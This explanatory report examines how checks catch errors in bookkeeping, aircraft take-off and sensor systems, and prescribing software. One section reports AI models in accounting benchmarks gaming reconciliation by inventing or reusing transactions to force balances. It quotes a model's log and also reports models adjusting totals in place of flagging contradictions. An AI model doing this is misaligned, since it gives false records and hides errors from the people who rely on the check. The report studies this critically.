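Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. Suppose a software company pays £1,200 to host its product on a supplier's servers. The bookkeeper should debit £1,200 to hosting, which is a cost of sales, and credit the bank account. If she debits office software instead, debits still equal credits, and the ledger still matches the bank statement because both show £1,200 leaving the account.

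| Error in recording the payment | Do debits equal credits? | Does the ledger match the bank statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra zero on the debit only | No | Yes |
| Extra zero on both sides | Yes | No |
| Payment recorded twice | Yes | No |
| Payment left out | Yes | No |
| Payment booked to the wrong expense account | Yes | Yes |

Together, the two comparisons catch every slip in the amount or number of entries. They miss the payment recorded in the wrong account because that mistake changes neither. The company's gross profit is £1,200 too high, although its net profit is correct. If the bookkeeper had recorded the payment as a purchase of equipment, net profit would probably be wrong too, and the books would still balance.

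This weakness is much older than learned models, which may no longer make the error more often than people do. In the 2025 Digits test, none of 19 general-purpose models assigned more than 70% of transactions correctly. For *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, Digits later gave models and outsourced accountants the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and the best models did better than the accountants. Digits sells a competing system, but a panel of independent accountants set the correct answers.

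### How many errors fixed rules can catch

A company's published accounts contain many figures that must agree with one another. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took the statements of 43 large American companies and made altered copies, each with one wrong figure. A program then tested 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements.

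The program caught every error in the links between one statement and another, but only 14% of inconsistencies between one year and the next. At its strictest setting, the size of an error had almost no effect on whether the program caught it. A 0.5% error failed the check if a rule covered the figure, and a 20% error passed if no rule did. An order-size limit, by contrast, catches large errors whatever their cause and misses small ones.

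With more rules, covering 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. Some of the extra rules worked only if the statements listed every component of a total. One compared capital expenditure with all the cash spent on investing, which also includes acquisitions.

Most of the learned models that Panda tested as checkers had the same trouble, and nine of the 14 flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. One added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the company's current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement did not list. The instructions included a checklist of simplified sums, which may have encouraged this mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and caught 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded as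 in real accounts.

A rules program can also miss an error because nobody has written a rule for it. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated 30 sets of Brazilian company books. Each contained one defect that fixed rules can find, such as a duplicate entry, and one that took judgement to find, such as a cost in the wrong period or personal spending recorded as a business expense. A rules program caught 28 of the 30 defects of the first kind and none of the second, for which it had no rules. The researchers point out that someone could write rules for those as well.

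In a later exploratory experiment with 60 sets of books, an agent added to a stronger set of rules contributed 9 correct findings and 123 false ones. Agents did better where a document's format made the rules fail. In one test, a rule missed all 15 defects that depended on a delivery date because the date was in an unfamiliar format, while an agent found all 15.

### AccountingBench

In these experiments, researchers planted errors in finished records. AccountingBench, which the research company Penrose published in July 2025, required models to produce the records themselves and get them past a check. Each model kept a year of books for a real software company, closing them month by month, and Penrose compared the balances with balances prepared by certified accountants.

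According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants' after the first month. Errors then accumulated until the balances were out by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose charted the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run may have been worse. All of the models are now out of date.

Members of Penrose's team explained the decline on the technology forum Hacker News, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. In the first month, the models had correct opening balances and eight months of past transactions to imitate. Later, a model might find that its opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It would then tend either to do nothing or to make one pass through the data without removing duplicates, which made the next month harder.

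Even so, the models kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose found that they sometimes did so by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make up a difference. One model's log reads: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Explicit instructions against this reduced the practice at first, but the models eventually stopped following them.

Newer tests show that models still struggle with long accounting tasks, though the published results don't include a count of forced balances. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks at ten fictional companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5 (since superseded), met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. On 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded in any of its eight attempts. In some failures, a model correctly identified a discrepancy and then omitted or contradicted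 it in the final entry. Scores depend heavily on the test, however. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), by the software vendor DualEntry, reports a score of 84.2% for the best of 42 models on different accounting tasks.

### How a visible check loses its value

Suppose a ledger shows £52,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows £50,200. The £1,800 difference comes from a £1,500 refund and £300 of bank charges that nobody recorded. Recording both would remove the difference, but so would inventing an £1,800 expense. Finding the refund and the charges might take hours, but inventing the expense only requires subtracting one balance from the other.

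If a firm closes 100 sets of monthly accounts, 20 might contain an error, and reconciliation might expose 19 of those. If the bookkeeper traces and corrects all 19, then 99 sets will be right. If she forces all 19 to balance, only 80 will be right, the same number as with no check. All 100 sets pass in both cases, so a manager who sees only the final results cannot tell which the bookkeeper did.

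A check loses value in this way when the producer of a record can see what the check measures and benefits from passing it. Someone who types an extra zero by accident is not trying to stay below the payment limit, so the limit catches a predictable share of such slips. A bookkeeper or model that adjusts its output until it passes can bring the catch rate close to zero, even for errors the check was good at finding.

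For a model, the gain may come from training that rewards success or from an instruction to finish the task. One member of Penrose's team described many of the failures as reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing it as intended. They also noted that accounting offers convenient intermediate rewards for training models. If passing a reconciliation check were one of those rewards, training would probably reinforce forced entries as well as correct ones.

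An experiment in *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows both a benefit and a drawback of letting models see the results of a check. Models read a fictional company's invoices, bank statements and other documents, then wrote journal entries and a balance sheet. In some cases the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. The researchers then added a program that compared each model's balance sheet with the one its own entries implied. The program showed the model the differences and let it revise its work once.

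| Model | Change in detecting contradictory documents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 (not statistically significant) |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 |

When the documents were consistent, the feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 points for these three models. The researchers scored the results against correct balance sheets that the models never saw, so the improvement was real. But when the documents were contradictory, the feedback covered only the totals, and the models tended to adjust the totals instead of flagging the documents. They had no explicit reward for agreement, so showing them the difference seems to have been enough to prompt this.

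### Whether people force balances less often

Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave as its models did. Several people in the Hacker News discussion disagreed. One commenter said that bookkeepers very commonly create transactions to reconcile the books, and another said these are usually called plug entries. In research described by a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Christopher Armstrong and colleagues argue that more serious manipulation, such as false company figures, depends on ordinary staff as well as senior executives.

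None of this establishes whether models or accountants force entries more often. AccountingBench measured how far balances drifted at a single company, and reported no count of forced entries for either group. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors*, reported a survey in which about a quarter of executives said that AI errors found by internal audits had reached the board or people outside the company. Without a comparable figure for human errors, that is little evidence about relative rates. A fair test would give bookkeepers and models the same books, containing an unexplained difference, and count how many in each group invented an explanation.

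Models may warrant more worry even if the rates are equal. An accountant can lose her job or licence over a false entry, so she has a reason to leave the difference unexplained. She can put the £1,800 in a suspense account, a temporary account for unexplained amounts, where a reviewer can see it. Also, if many firms use the same model, a tendency to force balances could affect all their books at once.

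### Records the producer cannot alter

The usual remedy is to compare each entry with documents that the person or model making the entry cannot create or change. One practitioner on Hacker News described a common version for purchases. Only a buyer can enter a purchase order, and the buyer also approves the goods when they arrive. The invoice goes to the accounts department, which can approve payment only if the invoice matches both the order and the record of receipt.

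Under this system, an invented £1,800 expense would fail because it has no order or receipt. Reusing an old purchase would fail too if the software allows each invoice to support only one payment. The bank statement should come directly from the bank, because an agent that supplies its own copy controls both sides of the reconciliation.

Software has to enforce the match. Another commenter recalled a firm whose rules allowed payments only to approved suppliers' bank accounts, but whose systems didn't stop staff from paying anyone else. An employee mistook a fraudster for a new supplier and sent about $100,000. Software that blocked payments to unapproved accounts would have stopped that one, whether a person or an agent submitted it.

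Matching documents does not catch a wrong expense account, because the £1,200 hosting invoice is genuine and its supplier and amount agree with the entry. Comparing the entry with earlier ones for the same supplier would catch a single lapse, but if a model has put hosting under office software every month, the new entry will match the old ones. Someone has to decide independently which account each supplier's invoices belong in.

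The check can also stop a lot of correct work if it relies on a model to identify the supporting documents. Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, so a rule requiring correct citations would stop them. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered the share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26. Conventional software that matches order numbers, suppliers and amounts would avoid some of this trouble.

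Real invoices still cause exceptions. An invoice may include a delivery charge that the order did not mention, or the price may have risen since the buyer placed the order. A manager on Hacker News described how, if the buyer is off sick, the supplier can stop deliveries and the factory can lose millions for lack of parts. The manager might then authorise a payment that breaks the rules. Firms need someone with that power, but an agent that prepared the payment should not have it, because it could then override a check that its own entry had failed.

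## Reasonableness checks and sensor comparison in aircraft

After an aircraft accident, investigators can often recover what the crew typed and said and what each sensor reported. They can then trace in unusual detail how an error got past a series of checks. Some of these are reasonableness checks, which compare a value with what is normal or possible in the circumstances. Others compare several measurements of the same thing, much as reconciliation does with accounts.

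### How a wrong weight affects take-off

Before take-off, an airliner's crew work out three speeds. The decision speed is the highest at which they can still start to abandon the take-off. The pilot raises the nose at the rotation speed. The safety speed is the minimum for the initial climb if an engine fails. A heavier aircraft generally needs higher speeds because it needs more lift.

Weight also affects the thrust setting. Airlines often take off at less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. On an Airbus, the crew enter a temperature higher than the real one, and the engine controls reduce the thrust. If the crew underestimate the weight, the aircraft accelerates too slowly and the pilot tries to lift off too early.

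In *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reviewed 31 accidents and incidents involving such errors between January 1989 and June 2009. Twenty happened abroad and 11 in Australia. Crews had used the wrong figure, mistyped the right one, failed to update it or left it out. In the worst case, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter used the weight from the previous flight, and all seven people on board died.

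The review covers errors that got through, so it cannot show what share of errors are caught. The ATSB cites a French study which found that errors of the same kind are frequent but that airlines' and crews' defences generally detect them. But in research on crew errors of all kinds, crews on one set of observed flights detected fewer than half of their errors, and checklists and similar defences detected only 0.8%.

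### Melbourne, 20 March 2009

*Tailstrike and runway overrun* (ATSB, 2011) traces one error through every check. An Emirates Airbus A340-500 with 275 people on board was about to fly from Melbourne to Dubai. Its flight computer held the correct take-off weight, 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and enter 362.9 into a separate laptop, which calculated the speeds and thrust. He entered 262.9, most likely because he hit the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it.

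| Laptop result | For 262.9 tonnes | For 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Rotation speed | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Safety speed | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Temperature for reduced thrust | 74°C | 43°C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

Green dot speed is the aircraft's most efficient speed with flaps and wheels up. It depends mainly on weight, so the airline used it to check for large weight errors. The flight computer and the laptop calculated it separately, and the two results had to agree to within 2 knots.

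The airline's procedures included five checks meant to catch a wrong weight, and a sixth that compared copied figures.

| Check | What the crew had to compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's review | Laptop entries with the flight data | The captain began it, but was probably distracted |
| Spoken weight check | Weights in the flight computer and laptop | The crew left it out |
| Data entry check | Speeds in the flight computer and on the flight plan | They matched, because both came from the laptop |
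| Silent weight check | Weights in the flight computer and on the flight plan | The crew skipped it or missed the difference |
| Loadsheet check | The same two weights, read aloud | The first officer read the wrong weight as 362.9 |
| Green dot check | Green dot speeds from the flight computer and laptop | The captain accepted 265 knots, although the laptop gave 225 |

The data entry check could not have caught the error, because it compared two copies of the same calculation and so could only find copying mistakes.

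During the loadsheet check, the first officer read the correct weight from the flight computer. He then misread the 262.9 on the flight plan as 326.9, and corrected himself to 362.9. He thought he had copied the figure wrongly from the laptop, so he changed the 2 on the plan to a 3. He acted in good faith, but the change removed the discrepancy without correcting the calculation, as a forced accounting entry does.

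Past experience may also have led the crew to focus on the wrong digits. Most of the weight errors the first officer had seen affected the last digits, so he usually concentrated on those. The ATSB thought the captain might have done the same with the green dot speeds, which both ended in 5. Reviewers with similar habits could miss a model's errors if they occur elsewhere.

The first officer noticed that the temperature looked high. He meant to check it, but other tasks distracted him and he expected a later check to find any error.

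During the take-off, the aircraft needed 2,418 metres to reach 144 knots. With the correct settings, it would have reached 149 knots in 1,710 metres. When the first officer tried to raise the nose, the aircraft was too slow to lift off, and its tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft became airborne three seconds later, beyond the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennae before climbing away. The crew later landed safely.

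### Why the wrong weight looked normal

The aircraft's maximum take-off weight was 372 tonnes, but it often flew with much less fuel. A range rule could have done little, as the aircraft's previous three take-offs show.

| Flight | Take-off weight (tonnes) | Peak acceleration (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Accident flight | 361.9 | 0.125 |
| Dubai to Melbourne | 324.2 | 0.204 |
| Auckland to Melbourne | 266.5 | 0.176 |
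| Melbourne to Auckland | 246.3 | 0.317 |

A lower limit of 265 tonnes would have blocked the entry of 262.9 tonnes, but it would also have blocked the correct weight for the flight to Auckland. The crew also had little sense of what weight was normal. They flew several types of Airbus, and in the previous two months they had seen take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes. They told investigators that the take-off figures had become "just numbers".

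A take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes was reasonable for the aircraft but not for this flight. The loaded aircraft weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, which would have left room for only 36 tonnes of fuel on a 14-hour journey. The aircraft was carrying about 135 tonnes of fuel. The ATSB suggested that crews could enter the weight without fuel, the fuel weight and the total into the laptop, which would check that they add up. This would catch a mistyped total, or a crew member entering the weight without fuel instead of the total, as happened on a Boeing 767 in Copenhagen in 1999.

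After the accident, Emirates required two crew members to calculate the take-off figures independently on separate laptops. This would catch one person's typing error, but not an error in a loadsheet that they both copied from.

Measured acceleration is a check that does not depend on copying. If thrust stays the same, acceleration is inversely proportional to mass, ignoring drag and friction, so an aircraft weighing 361.9 tonnes would accelerate at 73% (262.9 ÷ 361.9) of the rate implied by the 262.9 tonnes in the laptop. The crew had no instrument that showed this 27% shortfall, and all four pilots on board thought the acceleration felt typical of a heavy A340.

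Pilots cannot easily judge acceleration from experience, because the thrust setting varies with the runway and weather as well as the aircraft's weight. On the flight from Auckland, the aircraft was 8% heavier than on the flight to Auckland, but its peak acceleration was 44% lower. A useful check has to calculate the expected acceleration for each take-off.

### Airbus's take-off checks

Airbus has since added several automatic checks, which it describes in *Takeoff Surveillance & Monitoring Functions* (2019). The earliest ones check that the weight without fuel is within a permitted range and that the flaps match the crew's settings. They also check that the three take-off speeds are in the right order and leave enough margin above the speeds at which the aircraft would stall or become hard to control.

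A later set of checks calculates how far the aircraft will travel before lifting off and compares that distance with the runway available. It repeats the calculation after engine start, using the measured amount of fuel, and again when the crew apply take-off thrust, using the aircraft's actual position. It also warns the crew if they are on a taxiway or on a different runway from the one they entered into the system.

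The speed check would probably have caught the Melbourne error, because the flight computer had the correct weight. Airbus calculated that the aircraft could not leave the ground below 160 knots, even with the flaps set for its true weight, and the rotation speed calculated on the laptop was 145 knots.

A separate function warns the crew if the aircraft is accelerating more than 15% below the expected rate when it reaches 90 knots, early enough for them to stop safely. The errors it catches depend on how the expected rate is calculated. The Melbourne aircraft fell about 27% short of the rate implied by the weight entered in the laptop, but its engines were delivering the thrust the crew had set. A calculation using that thrust and the correct weight, which was in the flight computer, would have shown no shortfall.

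With the laptop's weight as the reference, the checks would deal with three possible errors as follows.

| Error | Weight range | Speed check | 15% acceleration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop weight 99 tonnes too low, as at Melbourne | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it |
| Loadsheet 20 tonnes too low, copied to both computers | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it, because the shortfall is about 6% |
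| Dragging brake | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the shortfall exceeds 15% |

At the Melbourne aircraft's true weight, the acceleration check would miss an underestimate of up to about 54 tonnes. A lower threshold would catch smaller errors, but would also make crews abandon more safe take-offs because of wind or small differences in engine performance.

Airbus concluded that its functions would detect most of the take-off events that airlines had reported to it over ten years. This is the manufacturer's own assessment, and it does not include a false alarm rate. Airbus warns that an outdated runway database can cause false alerts, and some aircraft have a button that turns off the runway checks.

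Many aircraft still lack these functions. Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024) describes the surveillance functions as available on every model in production, with acceleration monitoring on the A380 and A350. But according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), only 10% of the A320 family and 5% of A330s had the surveillance functions installed early that year.

These comparisons would work just as well if a learned model supplied the take-off data. If the model used the weight without fuel as the take-off weight, the speeds would still be too low for the aircraft.

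### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

The Melbourne checks failed mainly because people did not make the comparisons. On Qantas Flight 72, computers made such comparisons many times a second and still acted on false data. The ATSB explains how this happened in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, Western Australia* (2011).

The aircraft was an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. Its flight control computers used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down when the angle appears dangerously high.

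Three data units each supplied a reading. For most measurements, the computers used the middle value, so one extreme reading had no effect. If the readings were 2, 3 and 50, they would use 3. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the aircraft, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

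The computers instead averaged readings 1 and 2, one from each side, and used all three to check for faults. If a reading differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, they also held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.

These two time limits worked well together for the faults Airbus had considered. A brief spike would end before the 1.2-second hold did, and a lasting fault would lead the computers to reject the unit after one second. The computers therefore accepted the next average after the hold without comparing it with the third reading or limiting how quickly the value could change.

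On Flight 72, unit 1 sent a series of brief spikes. None lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, but one was present just as a hold ended. The table simplifies the ATSB's reconstruction, with all three readings at 2.3° before the fault.

| Time after first spike | Reading 1 | Readings 2 and 3 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
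| 0.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° (average of 1 and 2) |

The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A less severe dive followed almost three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

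Using the middle value would have prevented this, because two of the three readings were correct. But it would also have brought back the problem of two right-hand sensors being wrong at the same time.

The computers had other protections that did not help. Unit 1 labelled most of its false angle readings as valid, so the computers could not rely on its fault reports. Each flight control computer also ran two separately written programs, but both followed the same specification and accepted the same spike.

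The fault in unit 1 probably occurred when its processor attached one measurement's value to another's label. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that investigators considered many possible triggers, including a cosmic particle. They never established the cause. Peer reviews, safety analysis, testing and simulation during the aircraft's development had all missed the flaw in the comparison.

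The comparison was still very effective overall. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which the flaw made an aircraft dive. Airbus has since redesigned the comparison so that false data from any one unit cannot affect the result, according to the ATSB (2011).

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a simpler weakness. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), also conventional software, pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

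On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the angle-of-attack sensor supplying MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, gave falsely high readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees, so even a crude comparison would have exposed the fault.

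Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. With only two readings, software can detect that one is wrong but usually not which one. Switching off is reasonable when the aircraft can fly without the function, but a function that must keep working needs a third source or some other way to identify the faulty reading.

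Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limited its strength so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These limits contain the effects of an error even if both sensors are wrong.

Neither the Airbus nor the Boeing failure involved a learned model. In both cases, a protection designed around certain faults failed in a sequence of events that its designers had not planned for. Airbus had planned for a faulty sensor but not for spikes with that timing. Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS, but assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it quickly, and did not fully anticipate the effect of repeated activations and several simultaneous warnings.

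### False satellite positions

A working sensor can also receive false information from outside. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with imitations that give a false position or time. Jamming is usually easier to notice because the receiver loses its position. Spoofing can produce a plausible error, such as a position a few miles off, while everything appears to work.

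Many receivers compare the signals from different satellites. If one satellite is faulty, the measured distance to it will not fit the position calculated from the others. But someone who imitates the signals from all the satellites can make every distance fit the same false position, so the comparison finds no fault.

A better comparison uses an inertial system, which calculates movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes and does not need radio signals. Its calculated position drifts from the true one over time, so the comparison has to allow some difference. If the alarm threshold is 5 nautical miles, for example, a spoofed position that jumps 60 miles will trigger the alarm at once, but one that moves away from the true position by a mile an hour will take about five hours to trigger it, assuming the inertial system has not drifted.

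The comparison also fails if the two positions are not independent. Some navigation systems use satellite positions to correct inertial drift. If such a system accepts a false satellite position, its inertial estimate can gradually move towards it, shrinking the difference that should have triggered the alarm. An inertial system that receives no satellite corrections avoids this problem, though it drifts more.

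Radio beacons on the ground provide another source of position data. In a June 2025 plan, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airline association IATA called for keeping a minimum network of these beacons as a backup. They reported that losses of satellite signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. That figure shows that interference is growing, but it does not measure how often aircraft systems detect a false position.

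False positions can also affect other checks. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If that position is false, the system may warn the crew to climb when there is no hill ahead, or fail to warn them about a real one. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground below, can reveal some of these errors.

### Learned components with a simpler backup

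Engineers usually propose pairing a learned component that controls an aircraft with a runtime monitor, a conventional program that checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety boundary, such as a minimum height or maximum bank angle. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers can test more thoroughly. The learned model can then perform a complicated task without anyone having to prove that all its outputs are safe.

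The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary, while the backup still has room to recover. Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres and is descending at *v* metres per second. The backup can slow the descent at *a* metres per second squared, after a delay of *t* seconds. The drone will lose this much height before it stops descending:

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the monitor must take over at the following heights.

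| Descent speed | Height lost during delay | Height lost while slowing | Takeover height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 115 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 150 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 160 m | 280 m |

A monitor that switched at 110 metres would be too late in all three cases. A fixed takeover height of 280 metres would work, but it would interrupt many safe descents. Calculating the takeover height from the current speed gives the same protection with fewer false alarms, much as the payee limit did better than a fixed payment limit.

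The calculation assumes the backup will perform as expected. If strong wind or extra weight reduces its deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, a drone descending at 40 metres per second will lose 220 metres and end up 40 metres below the minimum height. Designers therefore need a margin for error, which again increases the number of unnecessary takeovers.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning suggests monitoring a model's output in real time and returning to a conventional backup if necessary, as one way to reduce the risk that remains after testing. It also calls for monitoring whether the model's inputs are within the conditions for which its developers have established its performance. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them.

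In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. It also distinguished models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. A fixed model is easier to assess because the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested.

Input monitors and output monitors catch different errors. If developers trained a landing model only on clear daytime images, an input monitor could hand over control in fog even if the aircraft's path still looked safe. It would not catch an error the model made on a clear day. An output monitor could catch a dangerous turn in fog or clear weather, but only once the aircraft neared a boundary.

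Neither would necessarily catch a model that lined the aircraft up with the wrong one of two parallel runways on a clear day. The images would be familiar, and the aircraft's speed, height and angle of descent would all be normal, so nothing would trigger the monitor to hand over control. Finding the error would require comparing the aircraft's path with the runway that air traffic control had assigned.

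The monitor can also rely on the same false information as the model. If both use the same spoofed satellite position, the monitor may calculate a safe distance from terrain that the aircraft is about to hit, and the backup would never take over even though it was working. To prevent this, the monitor needs at least one source that the false signal cannot affect, such as a radio altimeter for height.

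Engineers can find some systematic errors by reviewing a record of takeovers. If a drone's model descends too quickly on every approach, the backup may prevent each accident, but engineers will see from the repeated takeovers that the model needs correction. If the model follows a route that is 5% too long, it may waste fuel on every flight without causing a takeover. Engineers would have to compare its routes or fuel use with those of another planner to find the error.

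## Dose limits and safety rules in clinical systems

A child's dose of medicine often depends on body weight. Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and a database of medicines. If the order breaks a rule, the software warns the prescriber or blocks the order. Most American hospitals buy the database from a specialist company and choose which of its warnings to turn on.

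### What the rules compare

A dose range rule sets the smallest and largest normal amounts of a medicine, either for one dose or for a whole day. A weight-based rule divides the dose by the patient's weight and checks the result in milligrams per kilogram. An allergy rule checks the patient's recorded allergies for the drug or a related one. An interaction rule checks for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and a duplicate therapy rule checks for two current orders for drugs that do the same job.

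The last three rules depend on the patient's record being correct. In November 2025, a national safety alert in England warned that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* explains that penicillamine comes just above penicillin in an alphabetical menu. If a doctor later prescribes penicillin to one of these patients, the allergy rule may find no match. A model using the same allergy record would have the same false information.

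Duplicate therapy rules need to compare ingredients, because two products with different names can contain the same drug. Suppose two products each supply 1,000 mg of the same ingredient four times a day, and the daily limit is 4,000 mg. No single dose is unusual, and neither order exceeds the limit by itself. The error shows up only when the doses are added by ingredient, which gives 8,000 mg a day. A running total catches repeated payments in the same way.

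### A tenfold slip and an old weight

This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not medical advice. Suppose a medicine's normal dose is 15 mg/kg and the software has a single-dose maximum of 1,000 mg. A child who weighs 20 kg needs 300 mg. If a doctor types an extra zero, the order is for 3,000 mg and exceeds the maximum. If a model takes a weight of 12 kg from an old note, it orders 180 mg, which is 40% too little but passes the check because it is below the maximum.

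The maximum misses some tenfold slips too. A 5 kg baby needs 75 mg, and an extra zero makes that 750 mg, which is still under the 1,000 mg maximum. For this medicine, that maximum catches tenfold slips only in children who weigh more than about 6.7 kg.

A weight-based rule that accepts 10 to 20 mg/kg would catch the slip at any weight. Whether it catches a wrong weight depends on where the rule gets the child's weight. The last row of the table adds a common human error, entering the child's weight in pounds (44) as kilograms.

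| Error | Dose ordered | 1,000 mg maximum | 10–20 mg/kg, using the weight in the order | 10–20 mg/kg, using today's measured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 mg | Passes | Passes (15 mg/kg) | Passes (15 mg/kg) |
| Extra zero | 3,000 mg | Stopped | Stopped (150 mg/kg) | Stopped (150 mg/kg) |
| Old weight of 12 kg | 180 mg | Passes | Passes (15 mg/kg) | Stopped (9 mg/kg) |
| Pounds entered as kilograms | 660 mg | Passes | Passes (15 mg/kg) | Stopped (33 mg/kg) |

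The rule misses both weight errors when it uses the weight in the order, because the dose and the check then rely on the same wrong weight. One of the Melbourne checks failed for the same reason, when the crew compared two copies of a single calculation.

Even if the rule used today's weight, it would miss a smaller discrepancy. An old weight of 14 kg gives 210 mg, which is 10.5 mg/kg at today's weight. Raising the lower bound would catch that dose but would also block doses that doctors reduce on purpose, for example because a child's kidneys clear the drug slowly. The software could more simply insert the latest measured weight and reject one that is too old, so that neither a doctor nor a model would have to supply it.

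### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Smart pumps have a drug library with soft and hard dose limits for each drug. The nurse selects the drug and enters the rate, and the pump checks the resulting dose against the limits. This stops many overdoses caused by typing an extra zero.

A smart pump cannot check that the bag contains what the nurse selected. At 5 ml an hour, a bag with 1 mg of drug per millilitre supplies 5 mg an hour. If someone has hung a bag ten times as strong, the patient gets 50 mg an hour, but the pump still calculates 5 mg and gives no alert. *Defining electronic-prescribing and infusion-related medication errors in paediatric intensive care* calls the limits of smart pumps as a single defence "well recognised" and recommends research into barcode labels. A barcode identifies the bag, so it would expose this error whether the rate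 came from a nurse or a model.

### Measured catch rates

American hospitals can check their own rules with a test from the Leapfrog Group, a hospital safety organisation. Staff enter fictional patients into the hospital's live system, place a set of dangerous orders and record any warnings. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from hospitals that all used the same commercial database.

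| Dangerous feature of the order | Average share flagged in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as injection instead of tablet | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 78.0% |
| Duplicate therapy | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 22.0% |

In every category, some hospitals flagged none of the orders and others flagged all of them. With all its warnings turned on, the database flagged every order in every category except route, where it flagged half. The supplier of a hospital's main record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so Co and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the hospitals' own settings. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells the database, but the hospitals' results came from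 Leapfrog's test.

These scores cover only dangerous orders, so a system that warned about every order would get a perfect score. They also count a warning as a success even if the prescriber overrides it. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses*, found that staff at a children's hospital took corrective action after only 4% to 10% of dose alerts.

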